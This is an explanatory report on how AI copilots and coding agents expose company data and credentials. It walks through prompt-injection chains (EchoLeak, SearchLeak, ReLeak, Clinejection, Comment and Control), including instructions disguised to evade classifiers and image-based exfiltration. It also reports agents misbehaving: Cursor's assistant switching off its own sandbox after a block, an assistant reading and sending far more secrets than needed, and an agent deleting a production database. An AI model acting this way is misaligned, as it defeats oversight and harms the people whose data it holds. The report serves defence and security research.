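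This is another confused deputy problem, but here an employee can trigger it by asking the agent a question, without any planted text. Syskit found that 9% of organisations let an agent inherit the full permissions of whoever deployed it. Only 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access, although 91% were confident that they could see which agents were active and what those agents could access.

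Goel found the same problem in agents that run under one broad company account, and recommends on-behalf-of tokens, which carry the permissions of the person asking. The HR agent's search would then fail for any file that the employee can't open himself. Goel acknowledges that these tokens require more infrastructure to manage and can complicate work when permissions are narrow. They also prevent some useful agents from working, such as one that tells employees how much leave they have left without giving them access to the leave records. That agent needs its own identity with access to only those records, and software that returns only the row for the person asking.

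An answer can also reach people who did not ask for it. The Channel Agent in Microsoft Teams, a chat and meeting program, answers questions in front of everyone in a channel. Microsoft states that the agent checks the permissions of the person asking but not those of the other members, so it can summarise a document that some of them are not allowed to open. The person asking gets a warning about this. Administrators can switch the agent off, but they cannot use a data loss prevention policy to stop it from summarising labelled files. The agent also does not apply information barriers, rules that keep two departments, such as a bank's traders and its merger advisers, from sharing information.

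### EchoLeak: an email that nobody had to open

Copilot answers only employees who have signed in, but in January 2025 researchers at Aim Security (since bought by Cato Networks) reported to Microsoft a way for outsiders to get confidential information through it. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack. The attacker emails an employee, and when the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, confidential information goes to the attacker's server. The employee doesn't need to open the email or click on anything.

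The attack had to get past several boundaries, and each of them failed for its own reason.

The planted email does nothing until Copilot retrieves it, so the attacker wants it to match as many questions as possible. Aim's researchers wrote one long email with sections on many common office topics. Copilot's search selects text by relevance to the question, and it did not separate a stranger's email from internal documents in the model's input.

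Microsoft had a classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise planted instructions and block them before they reached the main model. The researchers got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. The classifier had to judge text by its wording, and a manipulative request to Copilot can look like a normal request to an employee. Ravia adds that there are few good collections of real attacks for training such classifiers.

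The planted text instructed the model to take the most sensitive information in its input and put it into a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot removed external links from its answers to prevent this, but the filter caught only the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, the simple formatting language the model writes in. It missed a second form that Markdown also allows. At this point the attack still needed the employee to click the link.

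The researchers then replaced the link with an image. Browsers load images by themselves, so the employee no longer had to click.

The last barrier was the browser's content security policy, which lists the domains from which a web page may load images. The list included Microsoft's own services but not the attacker's server. One Teams service would fetch the content of any web address passed to it, and the browser was allowed to request the image through that service. The policy applied only to the browser's requests, so it did not stop Teams from requesting the image from the attacker's server.

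The email also included an instruction not to refer to it "for compliance reasons", so Copilot did not cite it as a source. In *EchoLeak*, a case study of the attack, Reddy and Gujral (2025) note that the victim would have seen at most something like a broken image.

The theft was limited to what was in the model's input at that moment, including the conversation so far, anything Copilot had retrieved to answer the question, and details such as the user's name. An employee preparing a board meeting might therefore have leaked much more than one asking about the canteen menu.

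Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published its account in June, and customers had nothing to install. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that the flaw had affected no customers. The flaw's severity score, on a scale from 0 to 10, varies by source. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives 9.3, while Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists the American National Vulnerability Database's score of 7.5. An attacker anywhere could have used the flaw without an account.

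Ravia calls EchoLeak the first known zero-click vulnerability in AI. Willison, commenting on *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, describes it as an extended version of an attack that researchers had already shown in a dozen products, and as another case where his three conditions were all present. They differ mostly in emphasis. Sending data out in a web address was already a known technique, but Ravia says earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at the malicious material or could take only very restricted data.

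### SearchLeak: one click on a genuine Microsoft link

A year later the data security firm Varonis described another route, a three-stage attack chain, in *SearchLeak* (2026). The attacker sends an employee a link by email or any chat service, and the employee clicks on it. The link leads to the real Microsoft site, so filters that block suspicious domains let it through, as The Next Web points out.

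Copilot's enterprise search page accepts a query in the web address. Copilot treated the text of that query as an instruction and followed it without waiting for the employee to confirm. It didn't distinguish between what a user typed and what a stranger had put into a link. That distinction hardly matters in a conventional search engine, where the worst a stranger can do is make somebody search for something odd. But Copilot can act on the text, so a stranger could use a link to make it search the employee's mail and place what it found in an image address.

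Microsoft had software that turned images in Copilot's answers into harmless plain text, but it ran only after the model had finished writing. Copilot displays its answer while the model is still writing it, so the browser loaded the image as soon as it appeared and sent the request before the software ran.

The content security policy should still have stopped the request from reaching an outsider's server, but its list of permitted domains included Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's search-by-image feature uses Bing's own servers to fetch a picture from whatever address it receives, so it could relay the request, as Teams had in EchoLeak.

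SearchLeak let the attacker choose what to steal. Varonis lists email subjects and contents, calendar entries, and files in SharePoint and OneDrive that Copilot had indexed. The emails could include one-time sign-in codes and password reset links, which an attacker might use to take over the employee's other accounts. A takeover is worse than a leaked document because the attacker still has access after the theft.

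Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw critical, with a score of 6.5, and states that Microsoft had fully mitigated it, that customers had nothing to do and that nobody had exploited it. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) scores the same flaw 7.5. The main difference is that Microsoft's score treats the employee's click as a requirement. The attack Varonis describes needs the click, so 6.5 seems the better fit. But it is easy to get someone to click a genuine Microsoft link, and neither score measures how much confidential mail the victim has.

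### What the chains share, and ReLeak

In both attacks, Copilot retrieved only what the victim was allowed to open, so the permission filter worked correctly. Neither attack needed malware or a stolen password. The model treated a stranger's text as an instruction, the page turned the model's output into an automatic web request, and a trusted Microsoft service passed that request to a server the page itself could not contact.

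Varonis stresses that each link in its chain was necessary, so repairing any one would have stopped the attack. A vendor can therefore block such an attack quickly with a single repair, but the other weaknesses may remain for the next chain to use. The team that found EchoLeak tested this by having AI agents write and test malicious prompts. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, reports three more chains that the team found this way, none of which needs a click.

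Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) describes how the data got out in each case. One chain used an image address and Bing, much as SearchLeak did. In another, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a web address, and a Microsoft service that processes files in the background visited that address. The third used Copilot's code interpreter, an isolated environment for running small programs. It was supposed to have no outside connection, but the researchers got past its network restrictions and sent the data directly to their own server.

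Microsoft closed the code interpreter route on 17 September and the other two in November. It rated the severity of the code interpreter flaw 8.6. Cato knew of no affected customers. Microsoft had announced its repair of SearchLeak in June, so the reappearance of a Bing route in the autumn suggests that the repair did not cover every way of making Bing fetch an address.

The entry point had hardly changed either. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) quotes Cato's researchers as saying that Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed one "presented as a routine business requirement". EchoLeak had passed the classifier in January 2025 with a similar disguise. Cato, which sells protection for AI tools, concludes that there has been "too little progress". That is true of the part of the problem that lies in the model. However, Microsoft did close the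 reported routes by which data could leave, and researchers needed more ingenuity to find the later ones.

Nobody has reported a real victim of any of these five chains. Microsoft is in the best position to know of one because it runs the service and holds its logs, but it also has the most to lose from reporting one, and outsiders can't easily check. The requests that carried the data came from Teams, Bing and other Microsoft systems, so they would not have looked unusual in a customer's own logs.

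### Connectors: live queries and copied files

Many companies use other vendors' assistants alongside or instead of Copilot, and give them access to Microsoft 365 through a connector. The connector usually works with the employee's delegated access. Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* distinguishes two designs.

A live connector, which Microsoft calls federated, requests files from Microsoft each time an employee asks a question, and Microsoft checks the employee's current permissions. If the company removes her from a project in the morning, the connector can't retrieve the project's files that afternoon. The text it retrieves still goes to the vendor's servers, and the queries alone can reveal file names and project titles.

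A synced connector copies files, or text from them, into the vendor's own index, which makes later searches faster. The vendor then has to enforce the company's permissions on its copy, using the permissions recorded at the last update. An employee who loses access to a project's files can therefore keep reading them through the assistant until the next update. Similarly, if the connector copies a file while it is accidentally shared with everyone, correcting the mistake in SharePoint doesn't correct the vendor's index until the connector runs again. A theft from the vendor would also expose whatever the index contains.

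In May 2026 Microsoft tested four assistants by asking each to summarise the same SharePoint file under different protections. The table shows some of the results.

| Condition of the file | Microsoft 365 Copilot | ChatGPT Enterprise | Gemini Enterprise | Claude Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User may not open it | No access | No access | No access | No access |
| Labelled, with a policy that blocks Copilot | Blocked | Reads it | Reads it | Reads it |
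| Encrypted by its label, user may open it | Reads it | Cannot decrypt it | Cannot decrypt it | Cannot decrypt it |
| Encrypted by its label, with a policy that blocks Copilot | Blocked | Not processed | Not processed | Decrypts a preview |
| On a site limited to certain groups, user outside them | No access | No access | No access | Confirms it exists and summarises search metadata |

Microsoft tested its competitors' products in a paper that recommends its own. The policy in the second row was written to block Copilot, so it isn't surprising that other companies' assistants did not apply it. The result still matters to administrators who believe that a "Confidential" label keeps files away from all AI tools. The first row is the most reassuring, because basic permissions held for all four products. However, Microsoft notes that access through the synced versions of ChatGPT's and Gemini's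 connectors reflects the permissions at the last update.

Companies can also bring outside data into Microsoft's index through Copilot connectors. Microsoft's documentation says that Copilot Chat does not recognise sensitivity labels or encryption on this data. It adds that most outside data is unlikely to have either, except for Microsoft's own Power BI reports.

Copilot's live connectors can now write, update and delete data in other companies' services, according to Microsoft's release notes of 1 December 2026, quoted in KBY Technologies' *Copilot Federated Connectors Write and Delete Data*. Until then they could only read it. Xcelcor's *Copilot can now edit and delete data in your other apps* (2026) explains that Copilot asks the user before each change by default, but the user can select "Always allow" for a tool. Administrators can turn connectors off. An employee tired of confirming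 changes to the customer database may well choose "Always allow", and a planted instruction could then alter or delete records without anybody seeing a prompt.

### What a company can do, and Bargury's objection

Reviewing permissions helps against both colleagues and outsiders. A copilot that follows a malicious instruction in an email does so with the victim's access, so restricting a site that is open to the whole company also stops an attacker from reaching its files through just any employee. Sites without an owner are a sensible place to begin, because nobody will notice that they are too open. A review does not help with access that people need. The finance director must be able to open the payroll, for example, so an attack on her copilot can still reach it.

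When a review would take too long, administrators can limit what Copilot searches. They can exclude a SharePoint site from the index, but this also removes it from ordinary search, because Microsoft offers no way to hide a site from Copilot alone. Microsoft recommends doing this only for sensitive material such as payroll, HR or financial data. Another setting, Restricted Content Discovery, keeps a site's files out of Copilot's results unless the user has recently worked with them. Neither setting changes who can open the files. Restricted Access Control does, by limiting a site to named groups even if older shares or links gave other people access.

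Labels can protect a file wherever it is stored. If encryption lets people view a document but not copy text from it, Copilot won't summarise it for them and at most offers a link. The person who encrypted the document always keeps the right to copy, so Copilot can still return its contents to that person. A label on a team or site doesn't apply to the files inside it, and Copilot doesn't recognise labels that protect Teams chats. A company can protect its most sensitive files with Double Key Encryption, which stops Copilot from reading them even when they are open on the screen.

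The vendor controls most of the defences against outsiders. Ravia writes that, as far as the team knows, no administrator's setting could have prevented EchoLeak. Varonis advises cleaning the model's output before the browser displays any of it, and treating every permitted domain that fetches addresses on request as a possible route for leaking data. Blocking all remote images on the page would have stopped EchoLeak's zero-click version and SearchLeak, but not the two ReLeak chains that used generated documents and the code interpreter.

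Reddy and Gujral also propose separating external text from internal documents in the model's input, and limiting what data a text can reach according to its origin. Marking external text works only when the model follows the marks, which it usually, but not always, does. A hard separation would be more secure but would interfere with ordinary work. For example, to say what the company agreed with a supplier, Copilot needs the supplier's emails and the internal contract file together.

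Bargury doubts that companies can prevent exposure by adjusting access. He told *Fortune* that keeping sensitive data out of an agent's reach is "like playing a game of Whac-a-Mole", according to People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*. He argues that agents, which work on behalf of users and on their computers, find data that nobody explicitly gave them. He says companies should assume this will happen and focus on detecting it and reacting fast.

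The surveys lend some support to Bargury's observation, although his firm sells the kind of detection he recommends. If most companies need at least a day to list who can open their sensitive data, their permissions will have changed by the time they finish. Employees also create new shares every working day, and companies review permissions perhaps once a quarter.

Detection has weaknesses for copilots, however. When Brenda reads the restructuring plan, the log shows an employee opening a file she had permission to open, and a monitoring tool has to work out that she shouldn't have had that permission. To do so, the tool needs to know which files are sensitive, and identifying them is much of the work of a permissions review. Microsoft's audit records show that Copilot searched for something but omit the employee's question and Copilot's answer, which investigators must look up with a separate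 tool. Reacting quickly also helps little against an attack chain like SearchLeak, in which the data had left before Copilot finished writing its answer.

Closing a site that is open to the whole company removes all its files from every employee's results and from every future attack of this kind, whichever route the attacker uses to get data out. Each closure therefore achieves more than the comparison with Whac-a-Mole suggests. A company that can't review everything can start with the sites open to all staff and use monitoring to find oversharing the review missed.

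## What can a coding assistant reach on a developer's computer?

A coding assistant on a developer's computer runs as an ordinary program under the developer's account, so the operating system lets it open any file the developer can open and contact any server the computer can reach. It usually has no permission filter like the one Microsoft maintains for an office copilot's searches of company files. Heaton, a technology consultant, writes in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (2026) that this arrangement was reasonable when only the developer used the access, but that an assistant may also follow instructions in text written by a stranger.

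Developers' computers hold many credentials because developers need them to test and release software. According to GitGuardian (2026), a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, many of these credentials are stored in plain text. The table shows what a typical account holds.

| What the account holds | Where it usually is | What somebody could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Project folders | Copy unreleased products and look for weaknesses in them |
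| Database passwords and API keys | Settings files in the project folder, the history of typed commands | Read or change the data, including customers' data if the password is for the live system |
| Cloud profile | A folder in the developer's home directory | Anything the developer's cloud role permits |
| SSH keys, which open a connection to a server without a password | Another folder in the home directory | Log in to servers and, often, change code |
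| Access token for the code host | Settings files, environment variables | Read or change every repository the token covers |
| Package-publishing token | A settings file | Release a new version of a package that other companies install |
| The assistant's own key | The assistant's settings, environment variables | Use the AI service as the developer |
| Access to the internal network | The connection itself | Reach test systems and internal sites that outsiders cannot |

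Past thefts give a rough idea of how many secrets a coding assistant could reach. In 2025 attackers released malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool, that stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, according to Ganesan. The malware also ran AI assistants it found on those machines to search for secrets. GitGuardian counted 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 machines infected in a later attack, Shai-Hulud 2, but 59% of those machines were build servers, not personal laptops. Both counts are probably too low, because malware takes only what it looks for.

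An assistant that runs off the laptop can't reach the laptop's files, but it may still reach the internal network. OpenAI's Codex Cloud runs on OpenAI's servers, and companies can connect it to their private network through Tailscale, a tool for linking machines securely. Heaton quotes Tailscale's warning that by default Codex could reach "nearly everything" on such a network. Tailscale recommends giving the agent its own identity on the network, because otherwise it inherits the access of whoever generated its key.

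An assistant may send these secrets to its AI provider during ordinary work, or to an attacker after reading text written to manipulate it. An attacker may also steal the key that the assistant itself uses. An assistant can also cause damage without leaking anything. For example, a coding assistant deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS with no attacker involved.

### Secrets sent to the AI provider during ordinary work

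The language model usually runs on the AI provider's servers, so an assistant that reads a password file also sends the passwords to another company.

In November 2026 the security company NordLayer described a case, recounted in TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, in which a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to get an access token for GitLab, a code-hosting service, from a settings file. The same file contained production passwords, a token for an internal HR system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant needed only the GitLab token, but it read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks and sent the contents to the AI provider each time.

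It then started work in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the settings file. Instead of stopping, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. It wrote that it had leaked secrets into the session's output and recommended replacing them.

No safeguard stood between the assistant and the file. The operating system grants access to whole files, so a program allowed to read the GitLab token can also read everything else in the same file. The assistant was following the project's own instructions. Its admission at the end did little good because, as NordLayer's Vakaris Noreika points out, agents don't retain rules from one session to the next.

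TechRadar reports no misuse of the passwords. The AI provider is a legitimate supplier, and how long it keeps such text depends on the contract. Still, copies of the company's production passwords were in places it did not control, so the only safe course was to replace them. NordLayer found the case with its own monitoring product, but preventing such a leak doesn't require one. Storing the GitLab token in a separate file would have kept the other passwords in the settings file out of the model's input. A credential broker, which holds the secret and makes the authorised request for the agent, would have kept the token out too.

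In NordLayer's second case, a company's MCP connection appeared to prevent an assistant from opening pages on Confluence, the company's documentation platform. An employee asked whether a new API token would provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it did. The restriction applied only to the MCP connection, so the employee's account could still create a credential that bypassed it. According to TechRadar, the employee may only have wanted convenience.

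### Secrets sent to an attacker

Heaton describes a test, published by Adversa AI in October 2026, in which researchers asked GitHub Copilot CLI to read a single web page. Copilot CLI is a version of GitHub's coding assistant that developers use by typing commands. It was in autopilot mode, so it carried out steps without stopping to ask. The page contained hidden, scrambled instructions and the means to unscramble them. The contents of a settings file, of the kind in which many projects keep production passwords, arrived on the attacker's server 28 seconds later. Nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the machine.

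The safety filters scanned the text while it was still scrambled and detected nothing. The assistant then unscrambled it and treated the result as its own plan. Autopilot had removed the approval step at which a person might have noticed, and no rule on outgoing connections blocked the attacker's server.

One model carried out the attack in 50% of attempts, and two others refused. Copilot CLI can select the model automatically, and Adversa says that with this setting the user "does not choose, and does not see" which one handles the session. The same action could therefore lead to stolen passwords in one session but not in another. Heaton advises choosing the model by hand, which would help against this page but might not help against others.

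GitHub declined to treat the finding as a vulnerability, telling The Register, a technology news site, that the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content. That is partly fair, since the user had also switched off the approvals. But reading strangers' text is a large part of a developer's work, and attackers have even sent fake error reports through Sentry, an error-monitoring service. GitHub's own *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* warns that planted text can expose access tokens and confidential files, or run code, without the user's explicit consent.

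The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (2026) describes a similar flaw in another form of Copilot, which Microsoft did fix. A developer could open a Codespace, a ready-made working environment in the cloud, directly from a bug report, and Copilot automatically received the report's text as a prompt. Hidden instructions in that text could make Copilot leak a token that let an attacker take control of the repository. The developer had not asked Copilot to read anything, which may explain why Microsoft fixed this flaw, although the victim loses a credential in both cases. Adversa AI sells software that blocks dangerous actions by coding agents, so it gains when vendors leave such problems to their customers.

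### Files that configure the assistant before the first prompt

In Adversa's test, somebody had to send the assistant to the page, but files inside a project can affect an assistant before the developer has typed anything. Many projects contain an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md, that tells coding assistants how to work on the code. Projects can also contain settings files that name helper programs, such as MCP servers, for the assistant to start. A developer who downloads a repository gets these files along with the code.

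GitGuardian describes two cases in which the assistant acted on such files without first getting the developer's consent. In February 2026 the security firm Check Point disclosed that a malicious repository could make Claude Code send its requests, including the developer's API key, to an attacker's server before asking whether the developer trusted the project. Two related weaknesses let project files run code. Anthropic had patched all three by December 2025. In June 2026 Wiz, another security firm, disclosed that Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, started the helper programs named in a project's settings without asking. Those programs inherited the developer's live cloud credentials. Amazon has since fixed the consent step.

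Asking for permission doesn't help much if developers always agree. *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust* (Maher, 2026) summarises research by the monitoring company Datadog, which found that settings in a trusted project can run code in Codex and Claude Code before the first prompt or command approval. Adversa AI found that one click was enough for this in the command-line versions of Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and Copilot. Vendors tend to regard this as how the trust prompt should work. When the security firm Tenable reported a weakness in Copilot Chat, Microsoft replied that the behaviour matched the intended design of workspace trust, according to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*.

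Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes attacks through the small browsers built into coding tools. Forever Security, the firm that tested them, prepared a project that looked like a dull financial report. In Codex, Claude Desktop and Microsoft's editor VS Code, clicking one file in the project let that file read the rest of the disk. On the researchers' machine, it collected SSH keys, settings files and package tokens and sent them out. Claude Desktop and VS Code tried to restrict the file to its project folder, but the check missed background scripts that the file could start. Codex had no folder check.

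Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because the developer had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic accepted a report that another firm, Noma Security, filed one day after Forever's. Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October. Gal Weizman of Forever says that an assistant is unusable in an untrusted project, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". Weizman gives no figures, but developers who want to use the tool have a clear incentive to agree.

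In the same research, a web page hid a command for Cursor's assistant behind a harmless-looking button, and the developer had to press one key to approve it. Cursor's sandbox, which limits what a command can access, blocked the command. The assistant then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. Cursor has since patched the flaw.

Reading a stranger's code used to be fairly safe as long as the developer didn't run it. With an assistant installed, opening the folder and accepting the prompt may run the code, with access to everything in the table above. Datadog recommends treating a new project like any other potentially unsafe code, and opening unfamiliar repositories only in disposable environments without sensitive credentials.

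A hostile file can also come from outside a project. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Forever found an AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer, written for Codex and disguised as ordinary engineering guidelines. The file contained instructions meant to make a coding agent install a malicious package, but Forever's software stopped the attempt. Nobody knows how the file got there, but websites can save files to the Downloads folder without permission, and Codex trusts that folder once the user has worked in it.

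In Forever's tests, most of which used a harmless stand-in for the malicious package, Codex ran the package in more than 90% of attempts when researchers opened Codex in that folder and gave it any task. Codex also changed settings that apply to the whole computer, so every later session ran the attacker's command too. Forever sells protection against such files, but this file came from a real computer rather than a laboratory, which is rare.

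### The assistant's own key

An assistant needs a credential for its AI provider, either an API key or the token from the developer's sign-in. Forever tested whether an instruction file written by the researchers could make Claude Code give this token away. Claude Code was much harder to fool than Codex, but about half the time it accepted a change, presented as a company setting, that sent its requests through the researchers' server. Each request carried the sign-in token. When the researchers replayed a captured token, Anthropic's service treated them as the victim, and they took over the account.

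A thief with such a key can run up the victim's AI bill. In a lab test in November 2026, the security company Darktrace also used one to control a coding assistant remotely. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant*, the researchers found the key on a developer's machine that they had already compromised, then used it to direct Claude Code in plain English inside a simulated company network. The assistant gained access to an employee's account and copied out a 1 GB file. The orders and the stolen data all passed through Anthropic's own service, which a coding assistant contacts all day anyway, so a monitoring tool that looks for unusual destinations would have found none.

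Darktrace tested only Anthropic's platform, exploited no vulnerability in it, and has not seen the technique in a real attack. An intruder who already controls a developer's computer has many other options, so the key mostly helps the intruder hide and saves effort. Darktrace's chief AI officer, Tim Bazalgette, recommends treating an AI platform key as seriously as a production credential and using OAuth where the platform allows it, because OAuth credentials could not reach the feature the test used. Where only keys are available, companies should make them short-lived and limit what they can access.

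### Secrets in public code

Developers also publish credentials by accident. GitGuardian counted 28.6 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before and the largest annual rise it has recorded. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, an increase of 81%.

GitGuardian also found that 3.2% of commits (saved changes to a project) made with Claude Code's help leaked secrets, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. It cautions against blaming the tool, since developers still decide what to publish. Commits made with an assistant may also be larger, and more of them may come from people new to programming, who would leak more secrets with any tool. Although the comparison doesn't show that the assistant causes the leaks, it does show that AI-assisted code needs checking at least as much as other code.

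GitGuardian has a commercial interest in all these figures, and the article that contains them recommends its products. A count of secrets in public code is easier to check than a survey, but it depends on what GitGuardian's detectors recognise as a secret, and some of those secrets may no longer work. In the MCP configuration files mentioned earlier, fewer than one in eleven still worked. But companies are slow to cancel working secrets, and 64% of those GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

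The security firm Apiiro found that Claude Code can leak developers' secrets. Claude Code asks before it runs most commands, and a developer can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* explains that Claude Code then saved the approval in a settings file in the project folder, sometimes including the exact command and any password in it. Apiiro found 104,185 copies of this file on public GitHub, of which 1,122, or about 1%, held at least one real secret. More than a third of these secrets were for direct access to a database. Including older versions of the file, shared settings and saved chat transcripts, Apiiro counted 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. It did not test whether they worked, but one organisation confirmed that its key had been live.

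Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that Claude Code tells Git, the program that records a project's history, to ignore the file, so people must have added the published copies by hand. Apiiro objects that this rule stays on the developer's machine and isn't shared with the project. Claude co-authored the commit that changed the file in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*, which fits Apiiro's account better than Cherny's. Cherny also recommended secret scanners, but two common ones each caught only a little over half of the 1,122 files, and both missed 215. Scanners look for the typical format of a key, so they can miss a password that is an ordinary word in the middle of a command. GitGuardian later searched for the same leak and found more than 31,000 secrets, at least 5,000 of which still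 worked, according to Pplware's *Claude Code está a expor passwords e chaves secretas no GitHub*.

Attackers now use their own agents to search for such secrets. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes a GitGuardian test in which an attacking agent explored a simulated repository with nine planted credentials. It found eight of them in every run in which it investigated, even when the researchers had asked only for a general security assessment. One was a cloud key that a developer had deleted in the next commit but that remained in Git's history. The model declined to use the credentials it found. In a real intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in early November 2026, an agent found an application's secret on public GitHub and signed in as that application. Five minutes after its search began, it started taking data from Azure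 Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing passwords and keys.

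## What can go wrong when an AI developer runs in the build and release system?

A software company's build system is the automated service that tests, packages and releases its software. It often holds the company's most powerful credentials, which can be used to send code to every customer. Some companies now run coding assistants inside this system to sort bug reports, review proposed changes and fix errors without anybody watching.

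### How a build job gets its secrets

GitHub's build system, GitHub Actions, runs jobs described in a project's workflow files. Each file names an event and the jobs to run when it happens. The event may be a change to the code, a scheduled time, or a new issue, which is a bug report or request posted on the project's page. Microsoft (2026) explains that GitHub then runs the job on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine. Depending on the workflow, the runner receives the project's code, the text of the issue, a token for the repository, cloud credentials, and tokens for publishing packages. Many of these arrive as environment variables.

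A conventional job follows fixed steps. If a stranger's issue starts one, the job might copy the text into a log or notify a maintainer, but it won't act on what the text says unless a programmer has made a mistake. An AI agent in the same job reads the issue to decide what to do next. On a public project, anyone with a free GitHub account can write that issue. The workflow files are public too, so an attacker can look up which tools and secrets the agent has before writing the issue.

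Most projects rely on code review to keep out malicious changes, so a maintainer reads each pull request before accepting it. But an issue doesn't propose any code, so nobody has to approve it, and the agent's job starts as soon as a stranger posts it. With pull requests, an agent may read the title and description before any person does. Strangers can also hide text in an HTML comment, which the agent receives but the web page doesn't display. And an attacker who steals a publishing token can release a malicious version without adding it to the repository that reviewers check.

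Review does help when the attacker wants the agent to change the code. Microsoft found an issue, disguised as a feature request, that directed a project's agent to add hidden malicious code to a documentation page and open a pull request, which a maintainer could still have rejected. Microsoft believes the attacker was using a copy of a larger project to test which instructions worked.

### Clinejection

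Cline is an open-source coding assistant that had passed 5 million installs by early 2026. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added an agent to sort incoming issues, using Claude Code Action, Anthropic's component for running Claude in GitHub jobs. *Clinejection*, by security researcher Adnan Khan, describes how an attacker could have used a single issue to reach Cline's release credentials through this agent.

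Claude Code Action normally responds only to people who have permission to change the project. Cline had removed that restriction so that the agent could answer everyone. The agent could run shell commands, edit files and use the web, and the workflow put each issue's title directly into its prompt. However, Cline had limited the job's GitHub token to reading code and editing issues, and the only other secret was a key for Anthropic's service. Someone checking only the credentials would have considered the job low-risk.

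Khan tested the attack on a copy of the repository. The issue's title looked like an error message and told the agent to install a helper package before continuing. Claude Opus 4.5, the model Cline used, installed the package in every attempt. Packages can include a script that runs during installation, so the attacker's code ran before the model could inspect it.

With code running in the job, the attacker could use the cache, where jobs leave files such as downloaded packages for later jobs to reuse. On GitHub, every job on a project's main branch shares one cache, even if its workflow never mentions caching. A job can't overwrite an existing entry without a special permission, which Cline's sorting job didn't have. But since November 2025, GitHub had been deleting the least recently used entries as soon as a project's cache exceeded 10 GB. The attacker could therefore fill the cache with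 junk until GitHub deleted the genuine packages, then store altered ones under the same names.

Cline's nightly release job took its packages from that cache at about 2 a.m. UTC. The job would have run the attacker's code with access to the tokens for publishing to the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, which distribute editor extensions, and to npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Cline used these tokens only for test versions, but they also worked for production releases, because the two extension stores tie a token to the publisher, npm ties it to the package, and Cline used the same publisher and npm package for both. An attacker could therefore have used Cline's bug-labelling agent to send software to all of Cline's users.

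Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. Khan tried again on 8 January, on 18 January in a direct message to Cline's chief executive, and on 7 February, but got only a ticket number. Between 31 January and 3 February, the nightly release job failed in a way that matched the traces of Khan's published demonstration tool, so someone else had apparently already tampered with the cache.

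Khan published the flaw on 9 February. According to the company's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline removed the agent's workflows within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials. It replaced the tokens for the two extension stores, but for npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Staff then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one. On 10 February Khan received an anonymous email whose sender claimed to have working Cline credentials, and forwarded the information to Cline. The company replied the next day that it had revoked every token.

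At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The program was identical to the previous version, but its installation script also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project, on the user's machine. Monitoring by the security company StepSecurity detected the release 14 minutes later, but the package stayed available for about eight hours, until Cline released a corrected version at 11:23 a.m. and revoked the right token. Likhith (2026), of StepSecurity, estimates that people downloaded the unauthorised version about 4,000 times. The number of affected machines may be lower, since one machine can download a package more than once.

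Rizwan's description of the actual impact as low is fair, because Cline's audit found no unauthorised versions of its editor extension and OpenClaw did no damage. But the intruder could have used the same token to publish a program that collected every key on a developer's computer. Rizwan treats the sorting agent as the route by which the token leaked. Khan, writing before the release, called it the most obvious path but couldn't confirm that the intruder had used it.

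Cline has since removed the agent and stopped using the cache in any job that handles publishing credentials. It now publishes to npm without long-lived tokens, and checks that revoked credentials have stopped working instead of relying on a dashboard. Rizwan writes that giving a model shell access in a job that reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

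### Comment and Control

Cline had chosen its settings badly. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, with help from two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, showed that agents from three large vendors could leak credentials in fewer steps. Guan called the attack Comment and Control because it runs entirely through GitHub. The attacker posts text there, the agent reads it, and the stolen credential appears there for the attacker to collect. The table combines accounts from SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* and Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*.

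| Agent | What it read | What leaked | Bounty | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
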